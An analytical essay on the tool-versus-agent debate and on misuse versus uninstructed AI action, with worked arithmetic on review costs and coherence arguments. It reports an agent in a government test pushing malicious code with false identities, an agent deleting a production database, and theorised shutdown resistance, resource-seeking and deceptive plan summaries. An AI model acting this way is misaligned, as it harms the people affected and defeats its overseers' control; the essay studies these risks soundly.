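# Will AI systems become agents, and is human misuse the larger near-term risk?

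## What the two questions ask

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, for example by running code, sending messages or placing orders. A tool AI returns information or a recommendation and leaves every action to a person. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether advanced AI will move from tools to agents. A related dispute is whether more harm over the next few years will come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that act without instruction. The disputes are linked because criminals can use agents too, and because a system that only gives advice has few ways to act without instruction. Part of the disagreement arises because "agent", "incentive" and "larger risk" each have more than one meaning, and whether a claim is true can depend on which meaning is used.

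### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky set out the distinction in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every way that matters. He complained that the institute assumed such a machine would be an agent.

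His counterexample was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Nothing in the software would lead it to trick the driver.

On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably bring about and which other actions scored well. An agent executes A. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can make the system report its results instead of executing A. Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also have listed its best candidates with their scores. Karnofsky concluded that an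 AGI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same system in agent mode.

Stuart Armstrong replied in *Tools versus agents* that much of the danger comes from how the program summarizes its plans. The best plan for a large goal, such as curing a disease, will look something like a long string of commands, grants and emails, which nobody can judge without the program's own account of where they lead. If the program rates its summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, a flattering description of a terrible plan can get the highest rating. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system, and one commenter objected that Karnofsky had a more transparent and less powerful one in mind, which seems fair. Still, a weaker version of the worry applies to ordinary software, since a person who approves a command without understanding it has only nominal control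 over it.

The move from displaying an action to executing it can also be gradual. A programmer with a faulty program could use the same language model in three ways. First, she can paste the error message into a chatbot, read the suggested fix and type it in herself. Second, she can use a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands but waits for her approval before each step. This assistant is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it executes actions, but it does only what she has agreed to. When a person approves a system's actions or can stop them while it works, the arrangement is called a human in the loop. Third, she can tell an agent to make the program pass all its tests, then go home and return hours later to finished work and a log of several hundred commands that nobody read at the time.

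The model may be identical in each case but differ in autonomy, meaning how much it does between one human decision and the next. Karnofsky's essay already allows for degrees of autonomy. He imagined a tool that proposes what further data to collect, with people reviewing each proposal, and suggested that its operators could drop particular review steps once those steps had proved to work as intended. Each dropped step gives the system a little more autonomy. Whether AI has "become agents" therefore depends heavily on where the speaker draws the line, and it is more useful to ask how much autonomy people grant and for which tasks.

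Autonomy is also different from being goal-directed. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is best predicted, across changes in circumstances, by the outcome it steers towards. A script that copies files every night may run for years without a human decision, but if someone unplugs the backup disk, the script fails and does not look for another. A chess program is strongly goal-directed within the game, yet it may only suggest one move and wait.

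### Two senses of "incentive"

The claim that incentives push AI towards agency can refer to the incentives of the people who build it. A company may build agents because customers pay for finished work, or because a rival is about to build them. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose to build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He did not deny this, but replied that such a race calls for security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thought theories about giving an AI good goals would help little, because a programmer in that much of a hurry would not use them.

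The claim can also mean that a sufficiently capable AI system tends to pursue goals by itself, even if its developers wanted only an adviser. Armstrong described one way this might happen. A tool that ranks plans by how well they would work will tend to rank highly any plan that keeps a superintelligent adviser involved, because such help makes most plans work better. Its recommendations can then favour giving it a larger part in events even if it has no preferences of its own. The title of Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, blurs the two readings by attributing to the AIs a desire that belongs mostly to builders and buyers.

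Neither claim implies the other. Firms could sell very autonomous agents that never depart from their instructions, and a system used only to answer questions could tend to pursue goals. The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can learn a good deal from sales and usage records about what people want from AI, but almost nothing about what a model would do if its operator left it alone. To learn that, they need to run experiments on the model.

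### Who directed the harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts severe AI risks into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system does harm that it knows the developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system does not know that its actions will do harm. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to any one of them would have prevented the harm. These risks fall outside both disputes here. DeepMind leaves mistakes mostly to ordinary safety engineering and structural risks to society at large, and concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

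This division is hard to apply because it depends on what the system "knows". If two agents delete the same database, an investigator must establish what each had represented about the consequences before calling one case misalignment and the other a mistake. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what it had represented. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that a fluent account from the agent cannot replace tool logs, network records and the testimony of the people affected.

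Three US agencies have since published a definition that avoids the problem. On 16 October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

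National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that agencies define a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

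An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor, in the agencies' words, ["any adversarial source"] directed it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it the same way. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file and the agent follows it as a command. It also excludes models into which someone has deliberately built a hidden backdoor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security company executive, calls this a blind spot. It may well be one for victims, because the damage is the same whoever gave the order. But the exclusion is right for comparing human misuse with uninstructed action, because in the excluded cases a person intended the harm and used the AI to cause it.

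Uninstructed action is thus broader than misalignment, which is only one of its possible causes. It is also much broader than "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. If an agent makes one unauthorised payment and halts when its operator notices, that could count as a control incident, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe.

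The grid below sorts four cases by two separate questions: whether the AI was a tool or an agent, and whether a person directed the harmful act. Three of the cases are invented, and the other comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July 2026. Eurasia Review reports that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards on purpose, and its investigators found no resulting harm.

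| | A person directed the harmful act | Nobody directed the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool AI** | A fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank and posts it himself | A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a carer follows the advice |
| **Agent** | A criminal orders an agent to break into a company's network and lets it choose the steps | A test agent tries to slip malicious code into a real open-source project |

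Some real cases are harder to classify. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a May 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a whole production database along with its backups. Nobody asked it to do that, so the case belongs in the bottom right. But the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, and it is easy to confuse permission to use a command with an instruction to use it in a particular case. DeepMind's scheme would probably file the case under mistakes. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering new guidance with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another that would group misuse with malfunction and other unintended actions, so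 official categories may not settle such cases soon.

The bottom left of the grid matters most for keeping the two disputes separate. When a criminal uses an agent, that is evidence that people find agents worth using, but the harm still counts as misuse. Greater autonomy would not necessarily make uninstructed action a larger risk than misuse, because it also lets one attacker do the work of many. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) find a similar tension in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle some approaches need not. Some critics object to separating misuse from misalignment at all.

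### What "larger risk" means

Someone who calls misuse the larger risk may mean that it happens more often, does more harm in total, or is more likely to end in catastrophe. Misuse could account for nearly all the cases this year while AI systems acting without instructions carried the greater chance of catastrophe. Two people could then disagree about which risk was larger and both be right, because one was comparing frequency and the other the chance of catastrophe.

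One way to put frequent small harms and rare large ones on the same footing is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, added up over all the events in question. With invented numbers, suppose that AI-assisted fraud is certain to produce 10,000 cases this year at $5,000 each:

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

Suppose also that there is a 1% chance this year of a single event that costs $10 billion:

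0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The rare event has twice the expected cost of the frauds, but this result depends heavily on the assumed probability. At 0.5% the two are equal, and at 0.1% the rare event's expected cost falls to $10 million, a fifth of that of the frauds. A short record is not enough to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. If the chance stays at 1% a year, and each year is independent of the last, there is a 97% chance of three years without the event (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). A count of losses over those three years would then show only fraud. A list of known cases is therefore decent evidence about frequent harms but poor evidence about rare ones, which is part of the reason for recording near-misses.

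The rare event in this arithmetic could as easily be a deliberate attack as an AI acting without instruction, and small uninstructed errors could be as common as fraud. A large imagined loss does not settle the question by itself, because an expected harm calculated from a guessed probability is also a guess. Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes would justify supporting the Singularity Institute even if its chance of being right were infinitesimal. Expected harm also treats one loss of $10 billion as equal to two million frauds of $5,000, so people who think some disasters are beyond recovery will want the chance of catastrophe stated separately.

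The institutions quoted above also differ in what they measure. DeepMind's paper covers only catastrophes large enough to significantly harm humanity. The American definition of a control incident requires no damage, so it is suitable for counting cases.

"Near-term" here means the next one to three years, roughly to the end of 2029. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about future, generally intelligent agents, so their conclusions apply to the near-term comparison only to the extent that such agents arrive by then or today's systems already share the relevant traits.

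## Why developers and users might prefer agents to tools

Tool AI can replace agents only if people who get good advice from a machine are content to act on it themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that they will be. He argues that agents have an economic advantage, because a person who must approve every action becomes the slowest part of the work, and a technical one, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computation and tools.

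### The reviewer as the slowest step

People usually want advice as a means to something else. Gwern points out that a driver would rather arrive than receive excellent directions, and that an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, repeat the argument and contrast instructions such as "translate this text" with goals such as "increase customer satisfaction". They expect selection pressure to favour systems that can take on such goals, and call the economic incentives "inexorable". Neither they nor Gwern give figures for the strength of those incentives.

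His argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for working out how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If the part that improves takes up a fraction p of the original time, and it becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, with 60 minutes of machine work and 40 minutes of human review. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its work takes 6 minutes and the whole job takes 46, which is 2.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine could not bring the total below 40 minutes. If the firm also drops the review, the job takes 6 minutes, which is 16.7 times faster than the original.

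| Speed of the machine | Job with review | Job without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 times faster | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | 7.7 times |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 68 times |

The review takes 40 minutes in every row, but the firm gains more from dropping the review when the machine is faster. A manager might well keep the reviewer with today's machine, but if the machine were 100 times faster, a rival who dropped the review would finish 68 jobs in the time the manager needs for one.

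Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. He is therefore not surprised that the trading firm Knight Capital lost so much money before its staff could stop a faulty program.

However, Amdahl's law is about the time one job takes from start to finish. An insurer with 1,000 separate claims can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, so review adds to its wage bill but causes little delay. At $60 an hour, a 40-minute review costs $40. Delay matters most when a rival can act first, as in trading, or when each step depends on the one before. An agent that repairs a faulty program may run several hundred commands in sequence, and if a person has to approve each one, hiring more reviewers won't speed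 up the repair.

### Choosing data, computation and tools

Gwern considers the technical argument the more important of the two. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. He thinks almost every part of building and running an AI system involves choices the system could learn to make itself.

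The benefit is clearest when a program chooses its own data, because it can then learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a program has to find, to within a thousandth, the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". Given random examples, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose which points to ask about, it asks about the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. After ten questions, the remaining stretch is 1/1,024 of the line. In general, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed. Real problems seldom divide so neatly.

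Choices can also help within a single calculation. Attention mechanisms let a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and other designs let it spend longer on hard questions. Search programs can choose a network's size or how fast it learns. Outside the network, a system can learn from the results of its actions. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself and reached positions absent from those records, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern's other example is a robot arm that must learn to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so the arm can learn almost nothing from a data set of them, but it can make progress by trying its best guess and adjusting.

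Most of these choices do not make a system an agent in the sense that matters for safety. A network can use attention and train on carefully chosen examples and still be a tool AI. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between a program and its surroundings, and that the more layers a program can control, the more it can do. He notes that even Google Maps changes traffic, because so many drivers follow its directions. This is true, but a developer does not have to grant control of every layer at once. A system that can search the web gets much of the benefit of choosing data, and a firm can allow this without also letting the system send money.

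Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, doubts that acting contributes much to intelligence. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, he starts from the idea that more computing power generally produces more intelligence, however one defines it. He thinks the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict fixed data, such as the next word in a text. Training a large model can take trillions of small adjustments, and a system that had to act and wait for a reward before each one would never finish. Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5. On this view, an agent that trades shares is a huge predictor with a little further training and some prompts added, and tools and agents are specialised for different jobs and need not compete.

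Barak's argument is a good objection to the claim that intelligence comes mainly from acting. Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. But the share of computing power used for prediction is weak evidence of how the finished system behaves. The 99.9% figure was also an estimate for one generation of models, and developers can choose to devote more computing power to the later stages. Barak does not claim that people will refrain from building agents or that humans must always stay in the loop. If a thin layer is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, anyone who has the predictor can easily make an agent, which strengthens Gwern's economic argument even though it weakens his technical one.

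Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report its answer, as a tool does, so its options include all of a tool's. The best agent therefore does equally well where other actions are useless and may do better where they help.

Gwern's proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where actions do not help, and that it look far enough ahead for the benefits of its early experiments to outweigh their losses. These conditions are demanding because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers have to use what their training produces. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. A firm with a fixed budget might well end up with a mediocre agent when it could have had a good tool.

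The proof also assumes that "better" means a higher score on the measure the system maximises. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for better online ratings. An agent with more ways to act might buy fake reviews because that raises the ratings fastest. The extra options would then improve the score but leave the owner worse off. A tool could recommend the same thing, but the owner would have to read the recommendation and carry it out.

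The same reasoning can support human review. An agent that can ask a person for approval can also choose not to, so by Gwern's logic its best performance is at least as good as that of an agent that can never ask. The practical question is when a review is worth the time and effort.

### When dropping review pays

Speed and intelligence are only part of the calculation, because a mistake that a reviewer would have caught can cost far more than the review. If a firm cares only about average costs, it should drop the review when:

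cost of review saved > added probability of an error × loss per error

If a review costs $40 and dropping it raises the chance of an error by 2 percentage points, the break-even loss per error is $40 / 0.02 = $2,000. The firm saves money by dropping the review only if an error costs less than that on average.

The rule also implies that a firm should start by handing over the tasks that save the most review per dollar of expected loss. The figures below are invented.

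| Task | Review cost saved | Added chance of error | Loss per error | Expected loss | Saving per dollar of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program on a test copy | $40 | 2 points | $100 | $2 | $20 |
| Answering a routine complaint | $4 | 1 point | $200 | $2 | $2 |
| Paying a new supplier | $10 | 0.5 points | $50,000 | $250 | $0.04 |

The program repair comes first because review is expensive and the firm can throw away a bad copy. Automatic tests would strengthen the case, since they catch some errors without a person. The payment comes last, even though the agent rarely gets it wrong, because the firm may be unable to recover the money. Tasks whose errors stay hidden for months should also come late, since nobody can estimate the added chance of an error until the errors are found. An agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database and backups, when confirming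 each deletion would have taken seconds.

Progress in AI can move the break-even point either way. If better agents reduce the added chance of an error from 2 percentage points to 0.2, the break-even loss rises to $20,000, and many more tasks become worth handing over to them. But if better software cuts the cost of review from $40 to $4 while the added chance of an error stays at 2 percentage points, the break-even loss falls to $200. A firm might then keep human reviewers for work it would otherwise have fully automated.

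Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors but spoils 2% of correct work. If an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 jobs wrong, the reviewer fixes 80 and spoils 18, which leaves 38 wrong. If a better system gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer fixes 8 and spoils about 20, which leaves about 22 wrong, more than twice as many as without review. The reviewer adds more errors than they fix once the system makes fewer than about 24 per 1,000 jobs. A firm would then do better without review, however large the loss from an error, provided the reviewer's errors cause no larger losses than the system's.

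Gwern expects reviewers to reach this point partly because they lose their skills, as drivers do when they always follow GPS. He cites human-computer chess teams as a case in which the human went from an advantage to a source of mistakes.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Zhong that uses the same two error rates to determine who should make the final decision. Each decision-maker's score is the probability of correcting an existing error divided by the probability of introducing a new one, and those with higher scores should come later in the chain. The reviewer above scores 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. An AI checker that catches only 60% of errors but introduces errors into 1% of correct work scores 60, so it should check after the person, even though it catches fewer errors. Hadfield and Koh think that people will probably make the final decisions for now, but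 that further progress in AI could reverse the order or leave people out. They cite one fact-checking experiment in which AI alone already did better than AI and people together.

Zhong's model applies to decisions with two possible answers, where everyone agrees which is right and the only danger is an error in carrying it out. But people disagree about the right answer in many of the decisions they would most like to review.

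The average loss per error can be even harder to estimate than the error rate. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 errors cost $500 and the other one costs $5 million. The average is about $5,500, so a firm with a break-even loss of $2,000 should keep its reviewers. But if it has examined only 300 past errors, there is a 74% chance that every one of them cost $500. The firm would then wrongly conclude that it could drop the review.

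Copies of the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time, so errors may not average out across jobs or firms. Hadfield and Koh cite as a warning the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. A firm that calculates its losses one job at a time will miss this risk.

### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can have nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without building a general-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every possible skill. AI systems could also increasingly automate the development of new services to meet new demands. He calls the result "comprehensive AI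 services".

Some of these services would be agents with limited tasks, such as Drexler's example of a self-driving car, and he does not object to them. He argues against the single, self-modifying agent that pursues broad goals of its own, for which he finds the practical incentives "surprisingly weak". He and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest, because a world full of narrow agents would fit Drexler's model and confirm much of what Gwern predicts.

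Drexler answers the argument from speed by saying that human involvement is often part of the service. He describes an engineering system in which one component turns a customer's wishes into a specification, and others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. The customer looks at the results and changes the request. Under Amdahl's law this step counts as a delay, but the customer cannot get the right design without it. This reply works well when people discover what they want by looking at options. It is much weaker for the 40-minute review in the earlier example, where the reviewer only checks whether the work is correct and the customer would gladly skip the wait.

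Drexler also distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions. In missile defence or financial trading, AI systems respond faster than people, and he accepts that competition will push people to hand over control. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and their goals are often disputed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a leader to choose between. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades even though it provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. He concludes that senior decision-makers will keep their authority because giving it up would bring them growing risks and little benefit.

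One difficulty is that tactical decisions can add up to a strategy. If a retailer lets an agent set prices and order stock every hour, then by the time the board meets, the agent may have largely determined which products the company sells. The leader's control may also be only nominal. Drexler suggests that a leader under time pressure could glance at the options and choose on instinct.

The services model also has to compete with systems that are simpler to build. Drexler argued that a single general agent would have to contain all the complexity of the separate services, without any added benefit. Large language models have weakened this argument, because one model can now translate, write code and plan a project. Drexler has since accepted that they undercut it significantly, though not decisively. Separate components still have safety advantages, because engineers can test each one on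 its own and use competing systems to check each other's work.

Even in 2019 he thought general agents would probably be built unless someone actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to build them. He thought agents that try to make as much money as possible would be especially difficult to deal with. Such agents could also appeal to buyers. Hadfield and Koh quote a test for AI proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which the AI is instructed to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A collection of bounded services could help a person do this, but the person would still have to run the business.

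Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions how much the economic argument can prove about dangerous agents. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument that superhuman AI would threaten human survival, which begins with the claim that such systems are likely to be goal-directed. One reason people give for this claim is that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. In the version for a forum on effective altruism, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace objects that "goal-directedness" is a vague term, and that the kind buyers will pay for may differ from the kind that would lead a system to try to control the universe.

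A company will pay more for a bookkeeping agent that keeps looking for a missing invoice after the supplier changes its file format, but it gains nothing from one that tries to secure its own future as a bookkeeper. Economic pressure toward agency may therefore be strong until the agent reliably finishes the task, and weak or even negative after that. One reply is that some goals, such as "increase customer satisfaction", have no obvious stopping point, and an owner who profits from every extra sale may keep giving the agent more freedom. Grace's objection still applies to anyone who concludes that agents will seek power just because people will buy them.

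### Delegation and the law

Economists have long studied why people delegate decisions, and some of the reasons apply to AI. One is bargaining power. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. A buyer who badly needs a particular house could instruct an agent to walk away if the price exceeds a fixed limit. If the seller believes the agent will do so, the seller has a reason to lower the price. A tool cannot provide this advantage, because the buyer still makes the final decision and may give in. However, if both sides use agents that concede very little, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

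Delegation works less well when people cannot state exactly what they want. Economists compare this to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation that may arise. In a model by Liang that Hadfield and Koh describe, software copies of people search an unlimited pool of other copies for a good match. The search takes almost no effort, but each copy represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person. The model gives a reason to keep people involved even when agents are competent, but it is meant for cases such as finding a partner and would matter far less for buying printer paper.

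Liability for their agents' mistakes could discourage firms from dropping review, but it may not if firms pay for only part of the harm. Suppose again that dropping a $40 review adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an error, and that each error costs a customer $5,000. Dropping the review then adds $100 in expected harm, so the review is worth keeping. But if the firm has to pay only $500 in compensation per error, its own expected loss is $10. It will drop the review to save $40, and customers will bear most of the cost of the added errors.

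Under existing legal principles, a firm might be able to reduce its liability by giving its AI agents more autonomy. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that every AI agent that makes contracts must have a registered person or organisation responsible for everything it does. They point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control. The law on human agents also usually limits an employer's responsibility to acts within the authority the employer gave or appeared to give. The more general an owner's instructions to an AI agent are, the harder it is to say what the owner authorised or should have foreseen.

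Another option is to make the agent itself a legal person, as the law does with companies. A victim could then sue the agent, but would get compensation only if the agent had assets a court could seize. The firm using the agent would have little reason to pay for review unless its own money was at stake.

Regulators could act before any harm occurs. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might need licences to work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, as doctors do in medicine. Governments could also require tests before release, restrict agents to approved platforms, or keep some agents off the market. The cost of a licence is largely fixed, so it would discourage a small firm with a few hundred jobs a year more than a bank with millions. A law requiring human approval would directly block the saving if the approval involved a real check.

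Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His main example is military drones. He writes that the US Air Force had trouble hiring enough people to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that the demands of operations were gradually leading the overseers it had to approve decisions without really reviewing them.

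## Whether capable systems develop goals without being built as agents

An air force that lets the people overseeing its drones approve the drones' decisions without reviewing them has chosen to give the drones more autonomy. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a sufficiently capable system will tend to pursue goals regardless of what its owners choose. Steve Omohundro based this claim on the economics of rational choice, Stuart Armstrong on what a good planner would recommend, and Nate Soares on what it takes to finish a long task.

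### Coherence

Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives* by claiming that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its designers are very careful. The reasoning starts from circular preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this traveller starts in Memphis with $1,000 and will pay $10 for any move to a city he prefers.

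| Move | Preference behind it | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis to Chicago | Chicago over Memphis | $990 |
| Chicago to New York | New York over Chicago | $980 |
| New York to Memphis | Memphis over New York | $970 |

He is back where he began and $30 poorer, although he regarded every move as an improvement. After 33 laps he has $10 left, which buys one more ticket to Chicago. Philosophers call this a money pump, because anyone who sells him the tickets can keep taking his money.

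No set of scores can describe his preferences, since Memphis would have to score higher than New York, New York higher than Chicago, and Chicago higher than Memphis. Someone whose preferences contain no such circle can rank the cities and give each a number, called its utility. Choices under uncertainty then need a rule for combining the numbers. The standard one is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

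expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + ...

If a traveller values Memphis at 10, New York at 6 and Chicago at 0, a ticket with an equal chance of leading to Memphis or Chicago is worth 5 to him, so he should choose New York. If the chance of Memphis rises to 70%, the ticket is worth 7 and he should take it. Omohundro cites a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. He takes it to mean that others can exploit any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility.

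Markets and natural selection already push people and animals towards this kind of consistency, but only where a rival is currently exploiting a weakness. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite its own program to look for every weakness in advance and remove those that are easy to fix. He thinks such a system will also protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would not serve its present ones. He expects it to resist being switched off. For example, a chess robot that wins ten games a day would lose 3,650 wins if its owner switched it off a year early, and its utility function gives no weight to the owner's wishes. He also expects the system to try to acquire space, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. These tendencies are the "drives" of the paper's title.

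Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal, which already assumes much of this conclusion. The argument may describe how a goal-directed system would behave, but it gives no reason to think that a system for predicting text or displaying routes will turn into one. Ordinary chess programs beat the best human players without trying to stay switched on, because they search only through chess moves, which don't include preventing a shutdown.

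Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general problem. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. One can always construct the function afterwards by awarding a point for whatever the system did:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

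Suppose a robot twitches at random once a second for a minute. A utility function that gives one point for each second in which the twitch matches the one the robot actually made would score its sequence 60 and every other sequence lower. The traveller who pays $30 to return to where he started can also be maximising utility, if he values the trip itself. We therefore can't infer whether a system will resist shutdown from the fact that it "behaves as if it maximised expected utility".

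*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but points out that some systems are much more useful to model as maximizing a utility function than others. Writing down the twitching robot's utility function requires a complete list of its twitches, which doesn't help to predict the next one. "It is trying to checkmate" is a short description of a chess program that helps to predict its moves even in positions nobody has seen before. Being predictable from a short description of a goal is close to what it means for a system to be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but she claims only that coherence pushes systems towards goals, which can be true without a logical guarantee that they will have them.

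Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objected to an earlier step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that people cite and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which does not involve losses, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Other theorems about sets of bets that guarantee a loss do involve exploitation, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs.

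Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The album's owner may prefer neither to the other. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may well not. He calls this a preferential gap. It seems to leave her open to a money pump. She could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither swap goes against her preferences.

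She can protect herself by never taking an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z), she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. An AI system could avoid these losses in the same way, without maximising expected utility. This could matter for safety, because a machine with a preferential gap between its owner switching it off today and switching it off tomorrow would have no reason to give anything up for the extra day.

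Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They may be right, but he also shows that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness, and their objection to his definition does not fix that gap. Still, if a system cares about how the world turns out and is good at getting results, it will tend not to waste resources going in circles, and for many goals it will have some reason to keep running and gather more resources. The mathematics does not show that a system will care about outcomes, but developers may bring this about, because a company that rewards a model for finished work also penalises it for going in circles.

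### Planning

Armstrong argues, without relying on theorems, that a tool's advice may favour a larger role for the tool. In *Tools want to become agents*, he goes further and suggests that for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the AI may be its owner's most effective resource.

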